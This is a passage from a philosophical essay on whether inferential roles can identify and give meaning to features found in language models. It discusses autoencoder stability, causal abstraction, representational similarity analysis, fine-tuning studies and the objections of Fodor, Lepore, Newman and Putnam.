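It is still useful to check whether features are stable across training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is more than an accident of training.

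But a stable feature can have the wrong role. The simple penalty gave the most stable features in the table, and the same kind of penalty produced absorption in the toy model. If absorption lowers the loss, different runs may well all learn it, and a hundred runs could each produce an Asia feature that leaves out India.

A more drastic repair changes the language model itself. Barez and colleagues explain that a method can be guaranteed to recover the true features, apart from their order and scale, if the directions are close enough to being at right angles to each other. The directions in ordinary language models probably are not. The survey cites 2026 work in which Miller and others trained a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the autoencoder's directions towards right angles. Each activation vector then has only one description in terms of the features, and researchers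 can recover it reliably. This also removes most interference like that between *chess* and *measles*. But the training produces a different model, so researchers cannot use its features to learn how the original represented things. The method may be more useful for building a model with definite roles than for finding the roles in an existing one.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

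The problem grows if researchers allow features of any shape, not only directions, because they can then find almost any set of roles in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a common way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables with rules connecting them, so it specifies much of what an inferentialist would call the variables' roles.

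The test uses a reversible map, φ, which turns a layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers. Some positions in the list stand for variables in the algorithm. Researchers then proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to the layer's vector for each.
2. Copy the numbers for one variable from the second list into the first.
3. Use φ in reverse to turn the altered list back into an activation vector, and let the network finish.
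4. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. If φ leaves the vector unchanged, the test looks for variables in groups of units. If φ can only rotate or reflect the vector, the test looks for them in directions. With a nonlinear φ, the test can find variables in curved or scattered sets of states.

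Sutter and colleagues show that, with no limit on φ, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activation vector.
- At every layer, some vector would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
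- The network solves the task.

The second condition helps explain why. If every input has its own vector, the vector identifies the input. A complicated enough map can determine the input from its vector, compute the values of the algorithm's variables and put them in the right positions. After a swap, the reverse map can produce a vector that leads to the algorithm's output. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to give different inputs different vectors and be able to produce the outputs.

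Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network received four items and had to say whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for algorithms that compare the pairs, which would suggest that the network no longer held the comparisons separately there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy no longer fell in that layer, and it exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights.

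They also used Pythia models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, and could also match it to trained models too small to do the task. The researchers tested the maps on sentences left out of their training, so success on new examples of the same kind is not enough to show that a network uses an algorithm.

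The result is a warning for an inferentialist who wants to group a network's states by role alone, whether or not they resemble one another. Without some limit on which states can count as one item, a random network also has the roles. To find features, researchers therefore first need a limit that does not come from the roles.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. This restriction has some empirical support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses and represents nonlinearly. The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so it is not a counterexample. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables, and researchers are less likely to find them if they mostly look for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues think there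 is strong evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. That is consistent with finding no such variable in pretrained large language models, because a network may encode information in a form it doesn't use.

We could also restrict how complex the maps can be. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm. The most complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start, but a rotation did so only once training was complete. A role that we can find with a simple map in the trained network, but not in a random one, is therefore more likely to belong to the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps wouldn't settle every case either, because a linear map relates French and law to *sum* and *difference*.

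### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without unlimited maps, researchers can reach competing accounts of one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are each true or false. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and test it by the field's usual criteria.

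For example, a network could compute whether exactly one of two claims, A and B, is true in at least two ways. It could compute *at least one is true* and *both are true*, then check that the first holds and the second doesn't. Or it could compute *only A is true* and *only B is true*, then check whether either holds. Both methods always give the same output, but their intermediate steps have different roles. In the first, *both are true* implies *at least one is true*, while in the second, *only A is true* and *only B is true* exclude each other.

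Méloux and colleagues found that interventions on a network's intermediate steps often fail to identify a single method that the network uses. Different circuits (parts of the network) could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

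Boolean functions with a few inputs provide very little evidence, and a larger task would rule out more candidates. But a larger network also contains many more candidates, too many to list. A researcher who finds one account of a language model that passes the tests, such as the route from Dallas through Texas, usually does not know how many others would have passed. Méloux and colleagues mention the option of requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. For inferential roles, these could include stability across training runs, failure on a random network and success with a simple map. An account that met all of them could still have rivals, but a rival that re-split the features would also have to meet them.

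## Whether two networks can share a role

One researcher may label a feature "French text" in a Llama model while another uses the same label in a Gemma model. On the strong thesis, the two features mean the same thing only if they have the same role. But no two models make exactly the same inferences, so an inferentialist has to say how much of a role the features need to share. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that there is no good answer:

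1. If every inference helps to fix meaning, two systems that differ in any inference share no meanings at all.
2. If only some inferences fix meaning, the inferentialist needs a principled line between those and the inferences that only express what someone believes.
3. W. V. Quine showed that there is no such line.
4. So if inferences fix meaning, no two systems that differ anywhere share a meaning.

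According to Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Fodor and Lepore thought that if no two systems could share an inferential role, communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress would be impossible. In interpretability, no feature label would ever carry over from one model to another, or even to a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

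### All inferences or only some

The first step looks too strong. If two networks differ only in that *penguin* implies *flies* in one and not in the other, it is hard to see why this should affect the meaning of *measles*. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, point out that a change spreads to the whole language only if every word depends on every other, directly or through other words.

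Implication-space semantics provides such a path. Measles has nothing to do with flying, so the networks presumably also differ over whether *penguin* and *measles* together imply *flies*. The range of *measles* as a premise therefore includes adding *penguin* as a premise and *flies* as a conclusion in the first network but not in the second. So *measles* has a different role in each network, and so does every other sentence that is irrelevant to whether penguins fly.

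An inferentialist could compare the two roles over only part of the vocabulary. If we leave out *penguin*, *measles* has the same role in both networks. But we need a reason to leave it out, and the obvious one is that inferences about penguins don't help to fix what *measles* means. To give that reason, we have to distinguish the inferences that fix a word's meaning from those that don't, as the second step of the argument requires.

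Philosophers usually draw the line between analytic statements, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic ones, such as "Bachelors are untidy". In a network, we could try counting only the inferences that no added premise defeats. In the Tweety example, this would include the step from *penguin* to *bird* but not the one from *bird* to *flies*. This test is exact, but it depends on the vocabulary, because a new sentence may defeat an inference that survived all the old ones. It also includes inferences that have no exceptions but aren't part of a word's meaning. For example, every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but "heart" doesn't mean that.

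Networks have real internal boundaries, but none found so far separates meaning from belief. For example, we could count only what a feature's direction already contains and exclude what later layers compute from it. That would not separate them, because the *Einstein* direction that Leask and colleagues decomposed contained *starts with E* as well as *scientist*.

Quine's argument is less decisive than the third step suggests. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that attempts to define "analytic" rely on notions such as synonymy, which need the same explanation. He also argued that people can keep or give up any statement if they are willing to change enough others. This shows that nobody had a satisfactory definition of "analytic", but there could still be a distinction between analytic statements and others. Critics replied that people mostly agree about which new examples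 are analytic, so they must be responding to some real difference. This reply doesn't help much with features, because nobody has reliable intuitions about which of a feature's effects are part of its meaning.

### Are similar roles enough?

Perhaps two features need only similar roles, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, name Ned Block and Gilbert Harman among the philosophers who think similarity is enough for a theory of meaning. On this view, a network that gets penguins wrong has a slightly unusual *measles* feature, but the difference is too small to matter.

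There is some evidence that changes in a large system can stay small. Grindrod and colleagues studied models that represent a word by the words that occur near it. In the simplest kind, a word's vector lists how often it occurs near each of several other words. In their toy example, "dog" has 50 for "paws", 77 for "bark" and 3 for "wing", while "cat" has 48, 4 and 2. They distinguish absolute instability, in which the positions of words change, from differential instability, in which the distances between words change. They consider absolute instability harmless if the distances stay the same. They built two small language models and tracked both kinds of instability as the training text grew. Words that the text used more often and more consistently were more stable. They conclude that the remaining instability allows meanings to develop without making communication impossible. But these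 distances depend on which words occur together, and the wine and French example showed how much that can differ from which inferences hold.

Fodor and Lepore have two objections to replacing sameness with similarity. First, meaning should determine when a sentence is true, and similarity can't do that. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make "Nixon is dead" true. Second, similarity isn't transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions.

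Feature matching can also fail to be transitive. Paulo and Belrose counted two features as shared only if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. If a feature from one training run has a cosine of 0.7 with a feature from a second run, and that feature has a cosine of 0.7 with one from a third run, the cosine between the first and third features can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. Two features at right angles could therefore both match a feature between them.

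This hardly matters for some purposes. A researcher who wants a rough guide to a new model can borrow labels from a similar one and check them later. But Fodor and Lepore also observe that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, and much of thinking consists of telling such cases apart. If a company used a feature to detect malicious code, matching an older model's feature on nearly all text would not be enough, because the exceptions might be the cases it needed to catch.

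Their second objection is that things can only be similar *in some respect*. To say that two features have similar roles, we have to count the inferences they share. To count those, we need to know that the *coloured* feature which *red* activates in one network is the same as the *coloured* feature in the other. So we still have to decide whether features in different networks are the same, this time for the features that each inference leads to.

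### Churchland's state-space semantics

Paul Churchland hoped neural networks would provide the missing account of similarity. In his state-space semantics, a concept is a region in a space of activation vectors, and concepts are similar if their regions are close together. One of his examples is a space for faces. He gave it three dimensions for simplicity, though he thought people need at least twenty. Each dimension corresponds to a property such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie near one another.

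Fodor and Lepore reply that closeness depends on which dimensions we choose. If a space of faces uses the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, distances no longer predict which faces look alike. The dimensions also need meanings. If *dog* gets its meaning from its position on dimensions such as *furry*, then *furry* can't get its meaning from its relation to *dog*, and placing *furry* in some further space only postpones the problem. Churchland answered that dimensions get their meanings from causal relations to the world. But if *furry* can get its meaning directly from furry things, *dog* could get its meaning directly from dogs, and positions in the space would no longer be needed to explain meaning.

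Two people's conceptual spaces may also have different dimensions. Suppose Jill thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Tom has never heard of Guadalajara. Jill's space has a dimension that Tom's lacks, and the theory doesn't define how close her concept of Nebraska is to his. Two sparse autoencoders with different lists of features would raise the same difficulty.

### Correlating distances

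Laakso and Cottrell proposed a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions:

1. Give both networks the same inputs, and record the activation vector that each input produces in each network.
2. Within each network, compute the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances.

With *m* inputs, each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The result stays the same if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly rescale either network's vectors, and the networks can have different numbers of units. Three colour samples are enough to show how it works:

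| | Red | Yellow | Blue | Red to yellow | Yellow to blue | Red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Network Y | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 7) | (1, 9, 7) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Network Z | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Y has an extra unit, but all its distances are twice those in X, so the correlation between X and Y is 1. For X and Z, we subtract the average distance, which is 4 in both, leaving (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 1, and dividing by √2 × √2 gives a correlation of 0.5.

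X and Z contain the same triangle, with sides of 3, 4 and 5. They differ only in which corner is red and which is blue, and we know this because we labelled each corner with the colour that produced it. The method therefore uses the inputs to pair states in one network with states in the other, rather than comparing internal relations alone. Whether anyone could find the right pairing from the shape alone is a separate problem.

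Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they presented the samples in four ways:

| Encoding | What the network receives | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings of light at different wavelengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | The same readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
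| Gaussian | Each reading as a bump of activity spread over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's place in a list sorted by colour, as three digits | 3 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. The distances in any two networks trained on the same encoding correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, although the binary inputs themselves correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two. Correlations with networks trained on the sequential encoding were somewhat weaker.

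In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks trained on the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.934, but the average between networks trained on the real encoding and those trained on the sequential one was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason was shorter training.

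The low figure is a problem for a theory that identifies content with position. Both groups of networks had learned to sort the colours, but they arranged them very differently internally. Their roles are more similar, since the same samples produce states that lead to the same labels. However, a hidden state in these networks has only a limited role. It leads straight to one of five outputs, so there is no inference from *red* to *coloured*.

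Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can share a concept. They thought Churchland had used these results to answer a different question, how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. A dimension in Laakso and Cottrell's networks is the activity of one unit, whereas a dimension in a space of concepts is a property such as hardness. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but it is doubtful that they share a concept of rock.

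This example works better against Churchland than against the correlation method. Churchland thought networks could share concepts if the smaller space matched part of the larger one. The correlation method uses distances in the whole space, so if the test included turtles and the second person's beliefs about rocks moved *rock* closer to *turtle*, the correlation would fall. Fodor and Lepore's other example works against both. Suppose a certain state of some neurons makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons, connected to one another as before, into a larger brain, that state may have a different function or none.

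### Same distances, different roles

Network X shows that distances do not determine roles. Suppose a later unit is active when the second hidden value is above 2, so it responds only to blue. In a copy of the network, the later unit reads the first value instead, so it responds to both yellow and blue. The hidden states are identical in the two networks and the correlation is 1, but yellow has a different role in the copy because it activates the later unit only there.

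Roles can also stay the same when distances change. If we multiply the first hidden value by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, every later unit receives the same total input. The three states are now (0, 0), (30, 0) and (30, 4), with distances of 30, 4 and about 30.3. These distances have a correlation of about 0.01 with the original ones, even though no inference has changed. Similar geometry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to have similar roles.

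Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, raises a different objection. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned from the same colour samples, though in different forms, whereas people learn from different samples. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs can both tell dogs from other animals, but they know very different things about dogs. Philosophers call this extra knowledge collateral information, and Fodor and Lepore had challenged Churchland to explain how two people can share a concept when their collateral information differs.

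Calvo Garzon's example is a network that adds two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. Five well-spread pairs, such as (0, 0), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), are enough for it to learn addition. A network trained mostly on pairs with sums between 0.2 and 0.4 needs more examples but can learn to add just as well. Calvo Garzon predicts that the two networks would arrange their states differently, so the correlation would be low even though both had learned the same function. He did not test this, and addition is so simple that the two networks might turn out alike. But the objection shows that a fair test needs networks that differ in what they have learned about a subject as well as in how they receive it.

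Neuroscientists now use essentially the same method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method can give a high similarity score to systems that respond to entirely different things. Suppose every colour sample also contains one bright pixel, at (0, 0) for red, (3, 0) for yellow and (3, 4) for blue. A network that registered only the pixel's position would match Network X perfectly without responding to colour.

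They did this with the image-recognition network VGG-16 and photographs in ten categories. They trained it on ordinary photographs and measured the distances between categories in its representations. They then added a pixel to each photograph, choosing a position for each category so that the spacing matched those distances. Networks trained on the altered photographs learned to use only the pixel. They classified every altered test image correctly but did little better than chance without the pixel. On the altered images, their geometry matched the ordinary network's about as closely as another ordinary network's did. When the spacing of the pixels did not match the distances between categories, the similarity scores were much lower.

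Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch added to each image matched the macaques' brain activity as well as a network trained on normal images did, though there is no reason to think the macaques relied on the patch.

The experimenters had to place the pixels carefully, but such a match could also arise without this, because real categories come in groups. Cats and dogs are closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to an airplane, so a network that used only texture could have much the same geometry as one that used only shape. The score also depends on the test images, since two systems can match on birds and bicycles but not on dogs and airplanes.

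For an inferentialist, the pixel networks differ from the ordinary one in their entry moves. Changing the inputs reveals this difference, whereas the earlier yellow and blue example required testing what happens later in the network. A correlation between distances can't replace either test.

### One list of features for four models

Recent work tries to give different models the same dimensions from the start. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four small language models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activation vectors into strengths for a shared list of features, and its own decoder, which converts those strengths back into activation vectors.

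The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first cut each text into short stretches that end at the same point for all four. For each stretch, they rescaled the four sets of strengths, added them and kept the 128 features with the highest totals. The decoders then rebuilt the activation vectors from those features, including rebuilding one model's vector from another model's strengths. Half the time, the researchers used a single model's strengths to choose which features to keep, so that the autoencoder would also work when only one model was available.

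Tested on one model at a time, it explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. For a typical token, all four models selected 59 of the same 128 features. The strengths of a given feature in two models typically had a correlation of 0.785, which is 1.8 times the figure for separately trained autoencoders with their features matched afterwards. (Separate autoencoders are a weak comparison, since even two trained on the same model disagree about many features.)

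A description that predicted what activated a feature in one model also usually did so in the others, at least for features with clear descriptions. Under the stricter of two procedures, only about 11% of feature-model pairs met the standard for a clear description. Descriptions were much less consistent in how well they predicted a feature's effects, with a correlation of 0.37 between models, compared with more than 0.9 for the measures based on activation.

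Ognev and colleagues then used the input and output scores of Arad and colleagues. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. An output score only rates how well a feature steers, so the second correlation shows only that features which steer well in one model tend to steer well in another. Other tests compared the effects more directly. The sets of words that the same feature promoted in different models overlapped far more than those of mismatched features. Steering with the same feature also moved all four models towards the same concept, though the agreement was well short of complete.

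Ognev and colleagues write that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence", where semantic transfer means that a description still fits the text that activates a feature. A defender of the strong thesis would reject this use of "semantic", because features with different consequences would differ in meaning however similar their triggers were. On that view, the features in the experiment share the first half of a role, their triggers, and an unknown part of the second, their consequences.

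The shared list seems to meet Fodor and Lepore's demand for common dimensions, but the researchers matched the dimensions by giving all the models the same text. Fodor and Lepore could ask again why the relation to text shouldn't also fix the meanings. The inferentialist could reply that the text only determines which features to compare, and researchers can then test whether their roles match. Both this reply and the experiment are stronger if those tests are more independent of the matching. Training rewarded the four models for using the same features in the same way, so their agreement about when a feature is active is partly built in. Their agreement about a feature's effects is more informative because training did not directly reward it.

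### Features before and after fine-tuning

A model and its fine-tuned version should be easier to compare, since they have the same units and nearly the same history. Researchers usually compare them with a crosscoder, which learns one list of features from the activations of both models. Ognev and colleagues instead kept their finished list of features fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The result explained as much variation as the model's own autoencoder, so the old features could still describe the new model's states. It did not show whether the features still did the same things.

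How much fine-tuning seems to change a network also depends on what we measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activation vectors before and after training on four tasks, including mathematics problems and the use of software tools. The cosine between the old and new vectors stayed above 0.96. But when the researchers passed both sets of vectors through the same sparse autoencoder, the cosine between the resulting feature strengths fell as low as 0.557.

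Thresholds can produce this kind of gap. Suppose two features have directions at right angles, and each is active only when the activation vector measures at least 0.5 along its direction. Before fine-tuning, a passage's vector measures 0.52 along the first and 0.48 along the second, so only the first feature is active. After fine-tuning, the two values are swapped, so only the second is active. The cosine between the two activation vectors is about 0.997, but the cosine between the lists of active features is 0. How much the network's state has changed then depends on whether its later layers respond to the thresholded values or the underlying ones.

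The hardest case for an inferentialist is a representation that stays much the same while its effects change. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) cites several studies that suggest training a model to reason reuses representations the model already had. One of these, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), compares Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. The reasoning model often backtracks, dropping one line of thought and trying another, typically after writing "Wait".

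They gave the original model and the reasoning model the same written reasoning, in which another language model had marked where backtracking occurred. For each model, they averaged the activation vectors from about 8 to 13 tokens before those places and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine of about 0.74 between them. Adding either direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more, but adding either to the original model's activations had no such effect at any strength they tried.

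Ward and colleagues measured the direction from the original model against the model's vocabulary and found no significant tendency to favour backtracking words such as "Wait". They suggest that the direction represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently.

If so, fine-tuning has preserved the vehicle but changed its role. Someone who identifies features by what activates them would say that the feature is the same and the model has learned a new use for it. On the strong thesis, it is now a different kind of feature because it leads to backtracking. Of the two parts of content that Michael Dummett distinguishes, fine-tuning would have changed the consequences of application but not the circumstances.

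But a new consequence need not be part of the meaning. Suppose the direction means something like *this step may be wrong*, though this is only a guess. A student who learns to recheck doubtful steps gains a good habit, but "doubtful" still means what it did before. An inferentialist who wants to say the same about the model has to treat the link to backtracking as something the model does with the content, not as part of the content. This means separating meaning from policy, which resembles the earlier problem of separating meaning from belief.

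The study can't settle the question, because the evidence that the triggers stayed the same is limited. A cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. Ward and colleagues also found that the direction is present in much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and that the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. They think the direction is one of several components that work together, and they studied only one pair of models.

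A simpler test would use a feature whose triggers and consequences researchers already understand. They could fine-tune a model to answer every prompt in English, even those in French. A feature for French text would presumably still respond to French, but it would no longer lead the model to write French. If it still activated *the writer knows French*, and mention of a translation program still defeated that inference, the feature would have lost one exit move but kept most of its internal moves. An inferentialist could then reasonably say that the feature still means *French* and that the model has stopped acting on it in one way. If those inferences had also disappeared, and the feature now led only to a refusal to write French, the original label would describe little more than its triggers.

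## What inferential relations leave undetermined

Even if researchers had a complete list of the items in a network that carry inferential roles, and of the good implications among them, they would still have to work out which items to label *French* or *left*. Some features may have roles so similar that the list doesn't reveal which is which. There is also an argument from the 1920s that no list of relations, however detailed, determines what any of its items is about.

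### Exchanging left and right

Imagine a system with three sentences about a ball: *left* (the ball is on the left half of a table), *right* (it is on the right half) and *table* (it is on the table). The ball is never on both halves, and anything on the table is on one half or the other. Three sentences leave 26 implications to settle, and eight of them are good. The first two rows of this table contain two each:

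| Good implication | With *left* and *right* exchanged |
|---|---|
| *left* implies *table* | *right* implies *table* |
| *left* implies *right* or *table* | *right* implies *left* or *table* |
| *table* implies *left* or *right* | The same |
| *left* and *right* are incompatible | The same |
| *left* and *right* together imply *table* | The same |
| *left*, *right* and *table* are incompatible | The same |

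The exchange preserves whether every implication is good or bad, so it is a symmetry. In the notation of implication-space semantics, a symmetry is a one-to-one map π from the sentences to themselves such that ⟨Γ, Δ⟩ is good exactly when ⟨π(Γ), π(Δ)⟩ is good.

*Left* and *right* still have different roles in the strict sense. Adding *right* to the premise *left* makes the premises incompatible, while adding *right* to the premise *right* changes nothing. So we can tell from the roles that there are two sentences. But we had to name *right* to state the difference. If we called the sentences X and Y instead, we could tell that they exclude each other but not which of them means *left*. The marks for bees and wasps in Kant's logic of must and may had the same problem.

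One more implication can distinguish the roles of *left* and *right*. Suppose the left end of the table is by a door, and the system also has the sentence *near the door*, which follows from *left* but not from *right*. Exchanging *left* and *right* now turns a good implication into a bad one. But if we add *near the window*, and it follows from *right* in the same way, we can exchange both pairs at once and preserve every implication. Whether two roles are distinguishable therefore depends on the whole system.

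We can also use a link to an input to choose between the interpretations. If a camera activates X whenever the ball is on the left, X is the better candidate for *left*. But the link has to include the ball itself. If we know only that input unit 1 activates X and input unit 2 activates Y, we can swap the input units along with the sentences, and the pattern stays the same.

A language model takes tokens as input. Suppose engineers exchanged "left" and "right" throughout the training text and also exchanged the starting weights for the two tokens. Training would run exactly as before and produce the same network with the two tokens exchanged. An inferentialist would say that "left" in this network means *right*, which seems correct, since in the altered text most people write with their left hand. Asymmetries like this one also distinguish the two words in ordinary text. Exact symmetries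 are probably rare among the features of a large model, because each feature has so many connections.

### Newman's objection

A feature can have a unique place in the pattern of inferential relations even if the pattern doesn't determine what the feature is about. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), against Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the unperceived parts of the world.

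Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if we can pair their members one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though dots are nothing like people. But if all we know about a collection is that *some* relation gives it a certain structure, we know only how many members it has, because any collection of the right size has such a relation.

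The features *penguin*, *bird* and *animal* form a chain in which each implies every feature after it. The three can't be rearranged without changing which implies which, so the chain has no symmetries. We can define a relation on a teaspoon, a sock and a lamp that holds from the teaspoon to the sock, from the sock to the lamp, from the teaspoon to the lamp, and nowhere else. These objects then have the same structure as the features, so nothing in the structure makes the first feature about penguins rather than about the teaspoon.

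Newman thought it would not help to exclude "fictitious" relations like this one, which are only lists of pairs. He imagined four objects, *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between *a* and each of the others. Defined as a list of pairs, the relation is fictitious. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects exactly the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one.

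Russell's defender would then have to say that only *important* relations count. Russell had used this word to choose between interpretations of physics, but Newman pointed out that one of those interpretations involves our perceptions and the others do not. Relations among things nobody perceives can't be compared this way, so importance would have to be a basic quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that Russell had to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events being causally next to each other. But then it was unclear why we could not know other things directly too.

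Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the theory Newman attacked. On the first, the theory is only that some relations with a certain structure exist, which amounts to a claim about the number of things in the world. On the second, the theory picks out a particular structure and leaves open only which objects occupy it, so it is highly informative. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) similarly argues that Newman never showed that structural knowledge is uninformative.

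This helps with features, because researchers claim that a particular relation connects *Dallas* with *Texas*, such as one feature activating another, and not just that some relation does. An intervention could prove them wrong. Newman's objection is therefore weak against the first claim of the strong thesis, that role determines when two vehicles are of the same kind. It is a serious objection to the second claim, that role determines what they mean, if meaning includes what a feature is about.

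### When "cat" refers to cherries

Putnam (1977) gave a more ambitious version in *Realism and Reason*. He imagined a complete, consistent and simple theory that agrees with every observation, and asked whether it could still be false. He assumed that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory entails this.

1. By a standard result in logic, a consistent theory of this kind is true of some collection of every infinite size.
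2. So it is true of some collection with exactly as many members as the world has parts.
3. We can pair the members of that collection with the parts of the world and use the pairing to decide what each word refers to.
4. On that interpretation, the theory is true of the world.

So unless something rules this interpretation out, the theory cannot fail to be true. An easier version, which PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises, exchanges objects within the world, so that "cat" applies to cherries, for example. Suppose the world contains a cat called Felix, a cherry, a mat and a tree:

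| | Ordinary interpretation | With Felix and the cherry exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" refers to | Felix | The cherry |
| "Cherry" refers to | The cherry | Felix |
| "On" holds between | Felix and the mat; the cherry and the tree | The cherry and the mat; Felix and the tree |
| "A cat is on a mat" | True | True |

If Felix climbs the tree, the sentence becomes false on both interpretations, because we have redefined "on" to depend on where he is. The two interpretations therefore give every sentence the same truth value in every situation, so every implication stays the same. Connecting whole sentences to the right situations was enough to distinguish *left* from *right*, but it does not rule out the cherry interpretation.

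Putnam wanted to show that something was wrong with the idea of a world whose parts our words pick out independently of any theory. He did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. He thought that a theory based on use is the right account of *understanding* words, and denied only that use, insofar as it is in the head, determines a unique relation between words and real objects. An inferentialist who wanted only an account of understanding could agree with all of this.

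One might reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "causes" needs a reference too, and we can reinterpret it along with the rest. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objected that if reference depends on causes, a correct interpretation has to respect the actual causes, not just make our *sentences* about causes come out true. This seems right, and it is easier to see in a network than in a person. If a camera connects cats with a certain feature, the connection exists whether or not the network represents cameras or causes.

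Lewis also explained why relational descriptions often work well. Suppose a detective says that Jack did one murder, Jill did another, and the two are related in a certain way. If "murder" and the rest of the description already have meanings, the description can give both names their meanings at once. The problem arises only when every word in the language has to get its meaning from the others. Similarly, researchers who already know what *stripes*, *buzz* and *honey* stand for can use implications to identify *bee*, but they could not identify all four from implications alone.

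Lewis's own solution was that some things are more natural than others, and so are better candidates for reference. All the silver things form a more natural class than all the green things, and both are far more natural than a jumble of coffee, ink, a sparrow and a left shoe. In the small world above, cherries are as natural a kind as cats, so only the odd relation assigned to "on" counts against the second interpretation. If Lewis is right, features could have definite referents even without cameras. But role would then determine reference only in combination with facts about which classes are natural, so the strong thesis would depend on those facts too.

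### Roles that reach into the world

Lewis's preference for natural referents can't determine what a word refers to when the candidates are equally natural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in lakes and rivers is XYZ, not H₂O. Sally on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth make the same inferences with the word "water", but they seem to refer to different liquids, and H₂O and XYZ could be equally natural.

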